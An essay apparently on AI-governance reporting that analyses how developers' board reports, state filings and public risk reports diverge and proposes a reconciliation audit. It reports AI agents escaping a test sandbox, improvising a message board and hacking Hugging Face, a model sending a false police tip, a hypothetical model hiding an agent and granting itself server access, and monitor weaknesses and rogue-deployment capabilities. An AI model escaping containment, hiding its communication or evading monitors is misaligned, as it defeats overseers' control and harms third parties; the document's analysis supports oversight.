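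Neither the state laws nor the Code appears to set a period for keeping drafts. The simplest rule is to keep the frozen record, the delivered versions, the log and the signatures for ten years, which satisfies the states' five-year rule for unredacted information and the Code's ten-year rule for model documentation. Any draft or comment that shows someone changing a finding or a rating should stay with these records.

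The company can delete ordinary drafts, such as those that differ only in style, after perhaps 90 days if it follows a written schedule that covers every report. It must stop deleting relevant material once it reasonably expects a lawsuit or investigation, and it probably should expect one after 10 February. If a company destroys electronic drafts to keep them from an opponent, a federal court can tell the jury to presume that the drafts were damaging.

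### What Anthropic removed in August 2026

Anthropic's 186-page Risk Report of August 2026 is among the most detailed published examples of a redacted risk report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) led with the company's decision to raise its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings, meaning harm from models acting against their developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low". Like a company preparing a state filing, Anthropic had to decide how much the public could safely read. But the report is only a partial template for such a filing, because it is voluntary and Anthropic handles SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents.

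They handled the weaknesses in the monitoring system well, because readers of the public version learn what matters for judging the risk without learning how to exploit it. The public text says that there are simple ways to disable monitoring and that some agent use is not monitored. Only the unredacted version describes the specific weaknesses. The reason given, according to rud.is, was to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data.

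The section on protecting model weights is less helpful. It lists ten security controls, and Anthropic removed caveats from six of them without identifying which six. A reader deciding how far to trust the rule that two people must approve access to the weights can't tell whether it is one of the six. Grouping the removed caveats by seriousness would have told readers more, probably without helping anyone steal the weights.

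Anthropic also removed one entire incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes how the objection to this became public. Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The model's 24-minute review found the section it examined candid and largely faithful. But the review also judged the missing incident among the most informative about the models' alignment, called the public record "poorer for its absence," and argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted account.

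Anthropic printed the review and called its criticisms fair, but still left the incident out of the report. A model assessing a report on its own safety has a conflict of interest, as the model acknowledged in its review. Even so, the review caught something that human editors had accepted. Such a review would be more useful during the fourth step, while there is time to change the text. Anthropic said two of the other criticisms would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time.

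The policy commits Anthropic to disclose every redaction and to try to give a brief reason, which may be very general. A redaction marker can convey little. One line on the contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 report reads only "[Appendix redacted]", so readers know that an appendix exists but not its subject.

Under the policy, the full August text goes to the board, the trust and at least 200 employees. Outside review is required only when a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. The trust can also request one but, according to The Next Web, had not done so.

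METR, an outside reviewer, saw more of the earlier reports than the public did. For its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) gave METR all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR saw a draft internal review and five passages missing from the public version of the February 2026 report's section on automated research. It also received answers to more than two dozen questions.

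### Correcting what has already gone out

The August report also corrected the February one. From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rated and tested Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging of what they would have caught. Anthropic had not considered these platforms in the February report. It therefore raised its rating of the risk as of February from "very low" to "low", and published both ratings and the reason for the change.

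A correction is harder to notice when only the wording changes. In a copy of its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview from 7 April 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had an achievable path to speeding up its safety work enough to keep risks low. By 11 April, it claimed only an achievable path to "significant improvement", at least on the alignment failures it had already identified. The second claim is much narrower, but the overall risk rating is "very low" in both copies, so someone comparing only the ratings would miss the change. A change log should therefore quote the old and new sentences together.

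METR (2026) reviewed the first version it received of the February report's section on automated research, then wrote an updated review to match the changes it expected Anthropic to make. It published both reviews, with an appendix on the differences, and advised readers to refer to the original.

Companies also need to ask why they missed the mistake, because the same cause may have hidden others. After disclosing three cases in which its models had reached outside systems during tests, Anthropic (2026) found a fourth while gathering material for METR. Its first search had missed a set of transcripts. The company notified everyone affected and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

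The first correction in the hypothetical quarter concerns how long the second agent ran. On 13 February the company reports to New York that it ran for 20 minutes. On 24 February the safety team finds that it ran for six hours. The next day the company uses the six-hour figure in its California report and amends its New York report, although the law doesn't require the amendment. The frozen record gives the new figure and notes the old one.

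On Wednesday 14 April, after the launch, an engineer finds that the monitor recorded a fourth serious alert in January but failed to display it. The safety team corrects the record and looks for other hidden alerts, and the executive responsible for risk tells the committee that day. If the company confirms an updated Model Report on 21 April, the AI Office must have it by Wednesday 28 April. The 14-day limit in Delaney and colleagues' decision tree would also end that day, if it applied. The states should receive a corrected summary by 28 April, and the system card should change from three alerts to four, with a dated note explaining why.

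## How the versions come to disagree and what follows

A difference between the versions is a divergence only when it would change a reader's view of the risk and no stated redaction or difference of scope explains it. In the example quarter, the directors read that the company monitored 20% of sessions on its training cluster, and the public read "a much smaller share". This was not a divergence, because both groups would form much the same view of the risk and the company marked what it had withheld.

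Honest accounts of the same event can differ a great deal. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a report on how its models had broken into Hugging Face the month before, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published their own. OpenAI's report has 37 pages and theirs has 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had asked the two groups to study only 7 to 13 July, while its own report goes back to May. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that OpenAI, unlike METR, quoted almost none of the models' reasoning.

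Readers know that these differences come from scope and level of detail, so they can allow for them. The narrow scope was still a drawback, because OpenAI did not ask the outside reviewers to examine the earlier weeks, when its staff missed several warning signs.

### How divergence starts

The most innocent reason for the versions to disagree is that they were written at different times. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and that Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. A board paper written in August would have left out the tip in good faith, while a filing in October could have included it. The difference does no harm if both documents are dated and someone updates the directors. But if the directors use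 the August paper to approve a release in November, they are relying on evidence that the company knows is out of date.

Companies can also count the same events under different definitions. In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two federal security agencies published voluntary guidance on incidents during AI training and testing. Under this guidance, according to Hoefer, an event counts as a "control incident" if an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company notices any effect. Most of SB 53's incident categories require actual harm. A company could therefore correctly report 12 incidents to the federal government and none to Cal OES. Directors who read only "no reportable incidents" would not know about the 12 that quarter.

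Wording usually softens a little at a time. A tester writes that the model "hid" a second agent from an engineer. A manager changes this to "did not report", and a lawyer then changes it to "did not fully surface". Each editor compares the new sentence with the previous one rather than with the logs, so no single change seems large. If the directors receive the manager's draft and Cal OES receives the lawyer's, the two accounts will differ, and the state's version will sound like a description of a display fault.

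A filing can mislead by omitting a dissent, even if every sentence in it is true. In the example quarter, if the filing had given only management's rating of "low", officials would have thought the matter was settled, while the directors knew that the head of safety disagreed.

A warning that goes no further than a manager is harder to detect because it may be missing from every version. Comparing the board report with the filing then won't reveal it. The best-documented example of warnings stalling inside an AI company is the break-in at Hugging Face.

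### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full abilities, and the test environment was supposed to keep them off the internet. The models, working as agents, could fetch software only through an internal service. They found flaws in that service and used them to get out of the test environment.

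| Date in 2026 | What happened, by OpenAI's account |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the software service. Around the same time, an internal team sees an agent going online and using a message board that the agents have improvised. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to a security test and find a message board. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
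| 5 July | After the service crashes, responders find that someone has taken administrator control of it. They take it offline. |
| 7 July | Security tests resume. |
| 8–13 July | Agents get out again, find login details that people have exposed online, and break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident. |
| 19–20 July | An alert on OpenAI's own systems leads its staff to connect the incident to their models. |
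| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

A research model that OpenAI never intended to release caused most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards, also took part. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents downloaded four private code repositories and that Hugging Face found they had accessed five customer datasets while looking for answers to the test. OpenAI says its own customers' data and products were unaffected.

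The accounts differ on how OpenAI learned of its loss of control. OpenAI's report attributes the discovery to an alert on 19 July and the investigation that followed. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the company in November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI claims that it learned of the loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. Bonta alleges that the company had ignored or missed signs of the escape in the preceding weeks. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after someone had notified the FBI. These accounts overlap because, by OpenAI's own chronology, it knew of the attack by 17 July but did not connect it to its models until 20 July.

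### Who knew, and who was told

Months before the break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The New York Times saw the emails and reported on them in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). According to a further passage, which Marcus (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, the executives answered that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The claim that no extra security measures followed comes from the employees' account rather than the emails.

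OpenAI replied that it takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times article.

More important for the design of reporting, OpenAI admits in its own report that information it already had had not reached the people in charge. Responders had found a message board by 27 June, but when the company dealt with the second alert on 5 and 6 July, the message board and its significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Testing resumed the next day. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

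Nothing public shows whether any director knew of the emails or the alerts before the break-in. Afterwards, on 24 July, OpenAI said that the board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, had testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had delayed releases. But the power to delay releases would have done little here, because the research model was never going to be released. To prevent this incident, the committee would have needed reports on internal testing.

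Bonta has a particular reason to ask what that committee received. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a POLITICO article.

### What California and the EU learned

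California officials said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is unsurprising given the law's wording, since there is no report that the break-in hurt anyone or caused damage near $1 billion.

The one category that does not require harm, a model deceiving its developer, leaves more room for argument. The agents got around OpenAI's controls and communicated through a channel it had not intended. For the law to cover this, someone would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and did not merely escape its notice, that the test was not designed to provoke the deception, and that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

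OpenAI did notify EU authorities, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Brando Benifei's complaint that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post suggests that the notice came after the public announcement, or that nobody passed it on to the European Parliament. GovAI adds that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

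On the public evidence, the incident mainly exposes gaps in the laws. California had no mandatory report because the law probably did not require one, not because OpenAI gave the state a milder version. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). GovAI wants mandatory reports to cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use, which would have caught this one in May or June.

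The incident also shows a failure to pass warnings upward, but it does not show that OpenAI gave its directors and a regulator different accounts.

### More than 80 incidents, or 27

California Attorney General Bonta's lawsuit contains the closest thing to direct evidence that the versions disagree. Bonta says OpenAI recently admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua, citing the same complaint, reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

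The difference is large enough to change a reader's view, since someone who knew of only 27 would think the problem was about a third of its actual size. Whether it counts as a divergence depends on why OpenAI left out the others and whether it told readers. It may have published only the cases that affected outsiders, or it may still have been investigating the rest. If OpenAI told readers it was leaving out such cases, the two figures differ in scope; otherwise, the public received a milder version than the state did.

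OpenAI's public reply does not explain the gap. A spokesperson said the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and set up a framework for disclosing further cases (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The company also objected that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

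Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If so, the state has a count of the incidents but little of the evidence behind it. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

A misleading public version can be expensive even when no frontier law applies. The title page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The unfair competition law allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. California courts have sometimes counted a separate violation for each person who received a misleading message, so the total for a company with hundreds of millions of users could be far higher than SB 53's maximum of $1 million.

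### The Midas Project's allegation

An earlier dispute concerned SB 53 directly. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described it as the first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said it was adding safeguards as a precaution, though it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks.

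The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that under the framework, a model rated "high" for cybersecurity also needed safeguards against its own misbehaviour, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. It said OpenAI had released the model without them. SB 53 makes a large developer's framework binding, so on this reading the release would have broken the law.

OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous. In the safety report published with the model, it explained that it intended those safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods, and that it had judged this one could not. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". Fortune wrote that the case might become the first test of the law, but no public enforcement action over the release appears to have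 followed by December 2026.

The two sides disagreed about what OpenAI had promised, not about what it had told different readers. Even so, OpenAI's internal papers could help settle the dispute. If the directors or senior managers had adopted the narrower reading before the test results came in, and recorded why, OpenAI would have good evidence that it acted in good faith. If that reading first appeared in a draft written to justify the launch, the papers would help its critics.

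### How much evidence there is

No public documents show a frontier developer describing a risk one way to its directors and another way to a state. That is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because board papers are private and the states keep internal-use summaries confidential, so almost nobody could find out.

If OpenAI files every three months, it may have owed Cal OES a summary around the end of June. By then, an internal team had seen an agent online and responders had traced the alert of 27 June. Outsiders can't tell whether a summary mentioned either event or whether the directors had read about them.

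Directors can also know about a security failure for more than a year before the public does. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole details of its technology. The company told its staff and board that April, but the public learned of the theft only from press reports in July 2024, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. No frontier law required a public report at the time, so there was no public version to conflict with what the board was told.

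Conflicting documents are most likely to come out through lawsuits and investigations, as Kolter's testimony did in the Musk trial. Besides Bonta's suit, a group of 15 states is demanding information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports of a growing Federal Trade Commission investigation into OpenAI and other developers.

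### When the papers conflict in court

Suppose the board report of 9 March rates the risk of an attack on the training cluster as moderate, and the summary sent to Cal OES on 17 March rates it as low. The Attorney General could use the board report to argue that the company did not believe its own filing, which would undermine a defence of good faith. Hoefer notes that a candid report is valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor because it may establish what a company knew and when.

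The company might have a good explanation. The board committee suspended the model's access on 15 March, so the risk may have dropped between the dates of the two documents. Or the board report may have covered attacks directed by a person, which the state definition probably excludes. Either explanation will persuade a court more easily if someone wrote it down in March than if a lawyer offers it two years later.

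The executive who signed the summary may never have seen the board report. The ban on false statements applies to the developer, and neither state's law specifies whose good faith counts. Courts have not settled this question for companies generally. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury combine what different employees knew to decide what the bank knew, but other courts have refused to do so in fraud cases that require intent to deceive. A company therefore can't safely assume that keeping the signer ignorant will protect it.

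If the company instead reports a "moderate" risk to Cal OES and a "low" risk to its directors, the false-statement rule is less of a concern, because the state has received the graver warning. The problem is the directors' duty of oversight. The filing proves that someone in the company held the graver view, and shareholders could argue that the reporting system failed to bring it to the board.

This too can have an innocent cause. Lawyers tend to add worst cases to a filing for protection, while a slide for directors may have room for only one word per risk. The directors may face fairly little legal risk, because it is hard to prove that they consciously ignored a warning nobody had shown them. An executive who removed the warning from the directors' papers faces more.

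Before suing, shareholders in Delaware companies who have a proper purpose can look for such conflicts by inspecting the board's minutes and the material that directors received for their decisions, although amendments in 2025 made managers' emails harder to obtain. If a company gives directors a copy of each state filing, shareholders may therefore be able to inspect it too, though a court can order them to keep it confidential. This is a drawback of the attestation borrowed from insurers, but it is better than having to explain why the directors never saw the filing.

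### What investors read

Investors are another audience, and securities law gives them stronger rights than the frontier laws do. Rule 10b-5, the main federal ban on securities fraud, covers materially misleading statements in connection with buying or selling shares. It applies to public companies such as Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, and to private companies that sell shares to a few large investors.

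Listed companies must describe their main risks, and a common mistake is to present something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2018, Google staff discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. According to investors who later sued, an internal memo warned senior executives that disclosure would attract regulators. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then said in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court let the investors' main claims go ahead in 2021, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

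An AI developer could do almost exactly the same thing. If a board paper reports that a model escaped from a test, a risk factor stating that models "could behave in unexpected ways" would mislead investors to whom the escape mattered.

Definitions can also make two accurate reports differ, as the rule on cybersecurity incidents shows. A listed company must disclose a material incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The rule covers threats to the company's own systems and information, so a model that attacks only someone else's might not trigger it. OpenAI's agents also took administrator control of parts of the company's own research systems. OpenAI is not listed, but a listed company in the same position would have had to consider a filing for that part of the incident.

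Anthropic's position changed in October 2026, when it filed a registration statement, including a prospectus, for a planned public share offering. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, once the statement takes effect, buyers can sue over a material error or omission in it without proving intent to deceive. Anthropic itself would have few defences. Its directors could generally escape liability for the parts management wrote only by showing that they had investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the text. A director who relied on one slide about safety would struggle to show that.

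The prospectus describes a board committee on safety and risk. If investors sued, their lawyers would compare that description with what the committee received, and the prospectus with both the public and unredacted versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. The incident that Anthropic left out of the public version would be an obvious starting point. Whether the incident would matter to an investor depends on details that are not public. No conflict between these documents is known.

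The task is harder because the law tests a registration statement as it stood when it took effect, while a developer's evidence changes every week. In the same month that it filed, Anthropic disclosed the false police tip and 20 incomplete visa applications that a model had submitted to a live government website. Someone has to keep checking the prospectus against the common record until the registration statement takes effect.

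### The practical damage

Most of the harm caused when the versions disagree would never lead to a court case. A regulator that gets the milder version loses the chance to act early. If California had learned in June that agents were escaping through a software service, it could have asked other developers whether they used the same service in their tests. Google, Meta and Anthropic have since disclosed escapes by their own agents.

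Directors can approve something they would have refused on better evidence. In the example quarter, a director who saw only the average monitoring rate of 92% and the detection rate of 90% would put the chance of catching an attack at about 83%, which makes leaving the model's access in place look reasonable. On the training cluster, the chance was 18%.

Staff also notice what happens to their warnings. The emails that the two OpenAI employees sent to executives later reached a newspaper. In October, OpenAI's dismissal of safety staff who had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation led to a public dispute. Three former employees published a letter, and OpenAI responded with an internal memo and a public statement (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Colleagues may draw their own conclusions from the dismissals, whichever side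 is right.

A tester who sees a recorded finding left out of the filing has less reason to write down the next one. The directors' version and the state's version may then match because that next finding is missing from both.

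## Checking that the versions agree

A reviewer can find most differences by comparing the versions, but needs the raw test results to catch a finding that is missing from every version.

### A reconciliation test

The test has six steps:

1. List the material findings in each version. A finding is material if a reader who didn't know it would judge the risk differently. Ideally, a different person lists the findings in each document, so that nobody reads one with another in mind.
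2. Match the lists. Give each finding a row and each version a column, and note where a version omits the finding.
3. Compare the date of the evidence, the number, the stated confidence and the conclusion.
4. Trace each difference to the omission log or to a stated difference of scope. An explanation that someone thinks of only after the reviewer asks doesn't count.
5. Escalate what remains to the board committee, and hold back any version that hasn't gone out yet.
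6. Sample the raw results. Pick 20 material results at random from the test and incident logs and check that each one reached the common record. If one in ten never did, the sample would include at least one of the missing results about 88% of the time.

Suppose the hypothetical company from the earlier quarter plans to release a substantially modified version of its model on Monday 21 June 2027. Directors receive the board report on 8 June, with a draft of the updated Model Report attached, and meet on 14 June. The summary for the two states is due to go out on 17 June. Internal audit runs the test on Thursday 10 June and finds this:

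| Finding | Board report | State summary | Model Report | System card | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins by the model alone | 6 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 6 of 100 | Agree |
| Staged attacks that the monitor missed | 2 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 2 of 50 | Agree |
| Risk of help with biological weapons | Low | Low | Low | Low | Agree |
| Break-ins with a skilled person's help | 52 of 100 | Left out, with a note on scope | 52 of 100 | "About half" | Explained |
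| Monitoring of the training cluster | 95% of sessions | 95% of sessions | 95% of sessions | "Most sessions" | Explained by the log |
| A way to switch off monitoring | Restricted annex | Left out | Described | Left out | Explained by the log |
| Serious alerts | 7 by 28 May | 5 by 14 May | 7 by 28 May | 5 by 14 May | Update |
| Risk of sabotage by the model | Moderate | Low | Moderate | Low | Escalate |
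| Tests for deception | None seen, low confidence | None seen | None seen, low confidence | None seen | Escalate |
| Model gave itself access to a restricted server | Missing | Reported | Reported | Reported | Escalate |

The alert totals are easy to fix. Both are dated, so the auditor can see that two writers used an old export, and the writers update it the same day.

The error in the sabotage rating is more serious. After the safety team had raised the rating, someone copied the old "low" from the March summary into the new one, and from there into the system card. On deception, the shorter documents leave out the caveat that the model might have recognised the tests, which makes "none seen" sound much more reassuring than the evidence allows.

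The directors have the milder report, which leaves out the server problem. The head of research removed the item because engineers had already fixed the problem. It was still in the draft Model Report, but few directors would have found it there. The committee receives an addendum on Friday 11 June and can ask on Monday why the item was removed.

The auditor should list the gaps rather than give a score. A score of seven out of ten would look decent even though the three gaps include the company's main judgement about whether its model might act against the company.

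### Who could run it

No regulator automatically receives every document the test needs.

| Reviewer | What it normally has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Every version, the log and the record, if the company allows it | Distance from the managers it checks |
| Board committee | The board report and any filings the company copies to it; it can ask for the rest | Time and technical staff |
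| External auditor | Whatever its contract provides | A legal right to anything more |
| Cal OES | California's summaries and incident reports, and public documents | The board report, the log and any express power to demand them |
| DFS office | New York's summaries and incident reports, and public documents | The board report and the log |
| AI Office | The Model Report, European incident reports and public documents | The board report, unless it can demand it |

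Internal audit is well placed to run the quarterly test, provided it reports to the board committee. Many developers may have to create the function first, since their frameworks scored poorly on it in SaferAI's study. The external auditors that companies promised to appoint under the White House accord could then repeat the test once or twice a year and choose their own sample of raw results.

State officials can run only part of the test. They can compare a confidential summary with the system card, but to see the board report, a state would normally need its Attorney General to investigate and issue a subpoena. The DFS office may share its summaries with other government bodies, so it could probably let Cal OES compare the New York and California versions.

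### Can the AI Office demand board papers?

The AI Office has stronger powers. According to Martino Lena, it can demand documents under Article 91 of the AI Act, run its own evaluations under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93.

Article 91 lets the office request the technical documentation that the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess whether the company complies. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The office can appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

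Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the company to comply, to reduce a serious risk revealed by an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that ignores such a request risks a fine.

None of the three articles mentions board papers. The best argument that Article 91 covers them is that they fall under its phrase "any additional information". Article 55 requires a company to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and a board report may show whether the company took its own assessment seriously. A signatory of the Code must also explain in its Model Report how it decided to proceed. If the directors made that decision, their papers are the obvious way to check the explanation.

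A company could object that the information requested must be necessary, and that the Act regulates its models, not its board. This objection would probably defeat a request for a year of board minutes, but it is much weaker against a request for the pages on one model's risks, especially if the Model Report and an incident report already conflict. The office would therefore have a stronger case if it named the finding it wants to trace. No court appears to have ruled on this objection.

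These articles also give the office no power to search a company's premises or compel its staff to give interviews, so the office depends on the company to find and hand over the right documents. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the developers, which could reduce that dependence.

### What METR could and could not check

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the closest public example of such a test. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, shows how to judge an omission log. For each of the five passages Anthropic had removed from the public text, METR considered what kind of material was missing, whether the stated reason was right, whether the cut fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether it affected any disagreement between METR and Anthropic. METR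 found all five cuts reasonable but thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm. It also found two labels imprecise. A passage marked as intellectual property was only commercially sensitive, and one removed for public safety also concerned Anthropic's own security.

But METR didn't review whether the report should have included things that Anthropic told it only in private messages. In those messages, Anthropic said that an automated check for training tasks that reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, which staff then looked at by hand. It also disclosed problems with an experiment testing whether the model could complete a suspicious side task unnoticed. Comparing the redacted and full reports would not have revealed these problems.

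Raw data can expose errors that a comparison of texts misses. When METR reviewed the February 2026 report's section on automated research, it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as negative. METR considered the survey weak evidence anyway, partly because the sample was small. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low, but it accepted that conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests.

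METR's two reviews of the August report were done under quite different terms of access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based entirely on Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR had far more material for its other review, including training metrics, unreleased models' benchmark scores and interviews with staff, according to METR's list as quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.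 The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research, so anyone comparing the February and August conclusions would need to check which threshold each used.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning either. METR estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR had the right to disclose the existence of the redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know more about how much they are taking on trust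 than they would from most omission notices.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises the results, the companies' AI agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without any human's knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

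METR relied on the companies' word for some of this. It thought that monitoring the models' written reasoning was likely to work, partly because the companies said they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Some of the incidents it studied came from private reports by the companies, so METR could not count those that a company had missed or withheld.

Evaluators working on site still face limits. Charnock and colleagues report that METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident, but could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material to review that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments in which evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar work, and a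 stated reason for any refusal.

None of METR's reviews appears to have covered board papers or state filings. The reviews show that a company can let outsiders compare its private and public accounts of risk, but nobody has publicly tested whether a company's directors and regulators received the same account.

### California's new laws and proposals

California has enacted two laws that could supply reviewers. Governor Newsom describes SB 813 as a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI models and systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, who assess whether models and systems comply with state law. It also sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. Newsom has ordered state agencies to fast-track both laws.

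A verification organisation might therefore ask whether a model is safe, while a registered auditor might ask whether its developer broke SB 53. The reconciliation test fits the auditor's job better, because a gap between the board report and a state filing could be evidence of a misleading statement. But as the governor's office describes them, neither law specifically calls for that comparison, so a company would have to include it in the auditor's instructions.

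The recommendations California published on 18 November 2026 go further, but they are not law. They call for the state to set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. Outsiders would examine a model before its release, when the internal-use summary may be the only document the state has about it. Under the recommendations, the state could also order an emergency shutdown and cap the development and use of AI that designs its own successors.

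The governor's office presents mandatory outside oversight as new, which suggests that SB 813 and AB 1405 do not already require it. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so a new governor and the legislature will decide what happens to the proposals. The yearly audit under Illinois's law covers compliance with that law and may not extend to board papers.

### Objections to relying on these checks

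Two versions can agree and both be wrong, especially if they come from the same record. Martino Lena writes that when GPT-6 Astra refused a dangerous task during a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, since the model might have been capable but unwilling. OpenAI disclosed this cautious choice. A company that counted refusals as failures would make its model look less capable in both versions, and they would still agree.

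Sampling the raw results would not catch this either, because the scores would have been copied into the record correctly. To catch it, an outsider has to rescore some of the runs or repeat the test. Comparing the versions is still worthwhile because it shows whether directors and officials are arguing about the same evidence.

Auditors may also go easy on a company that pays them. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR accepts no payment for its assessments, which avoids the most obvious form of this problem. But companies give METR tokens and access to their models, and an evaluator that wants access next year has a reason to stay on good terms with them. METR's published criticisms of Anthropic suggest that this pressure is not overwhelming. They are weaker evidence about other companies, because Anthropic chose to invite scrutiny, and a company with more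 to hide might not.

A company can reduce the auditor's dependence by having the board committee hire, pay and dismiss it, and by appointing it for a fixed term. The contract should let the auditor disclose that an unexplained gap exists even if the company redacts the details. AB 1405's independence standards may help, depending on how strictly the state writes and enforces them.

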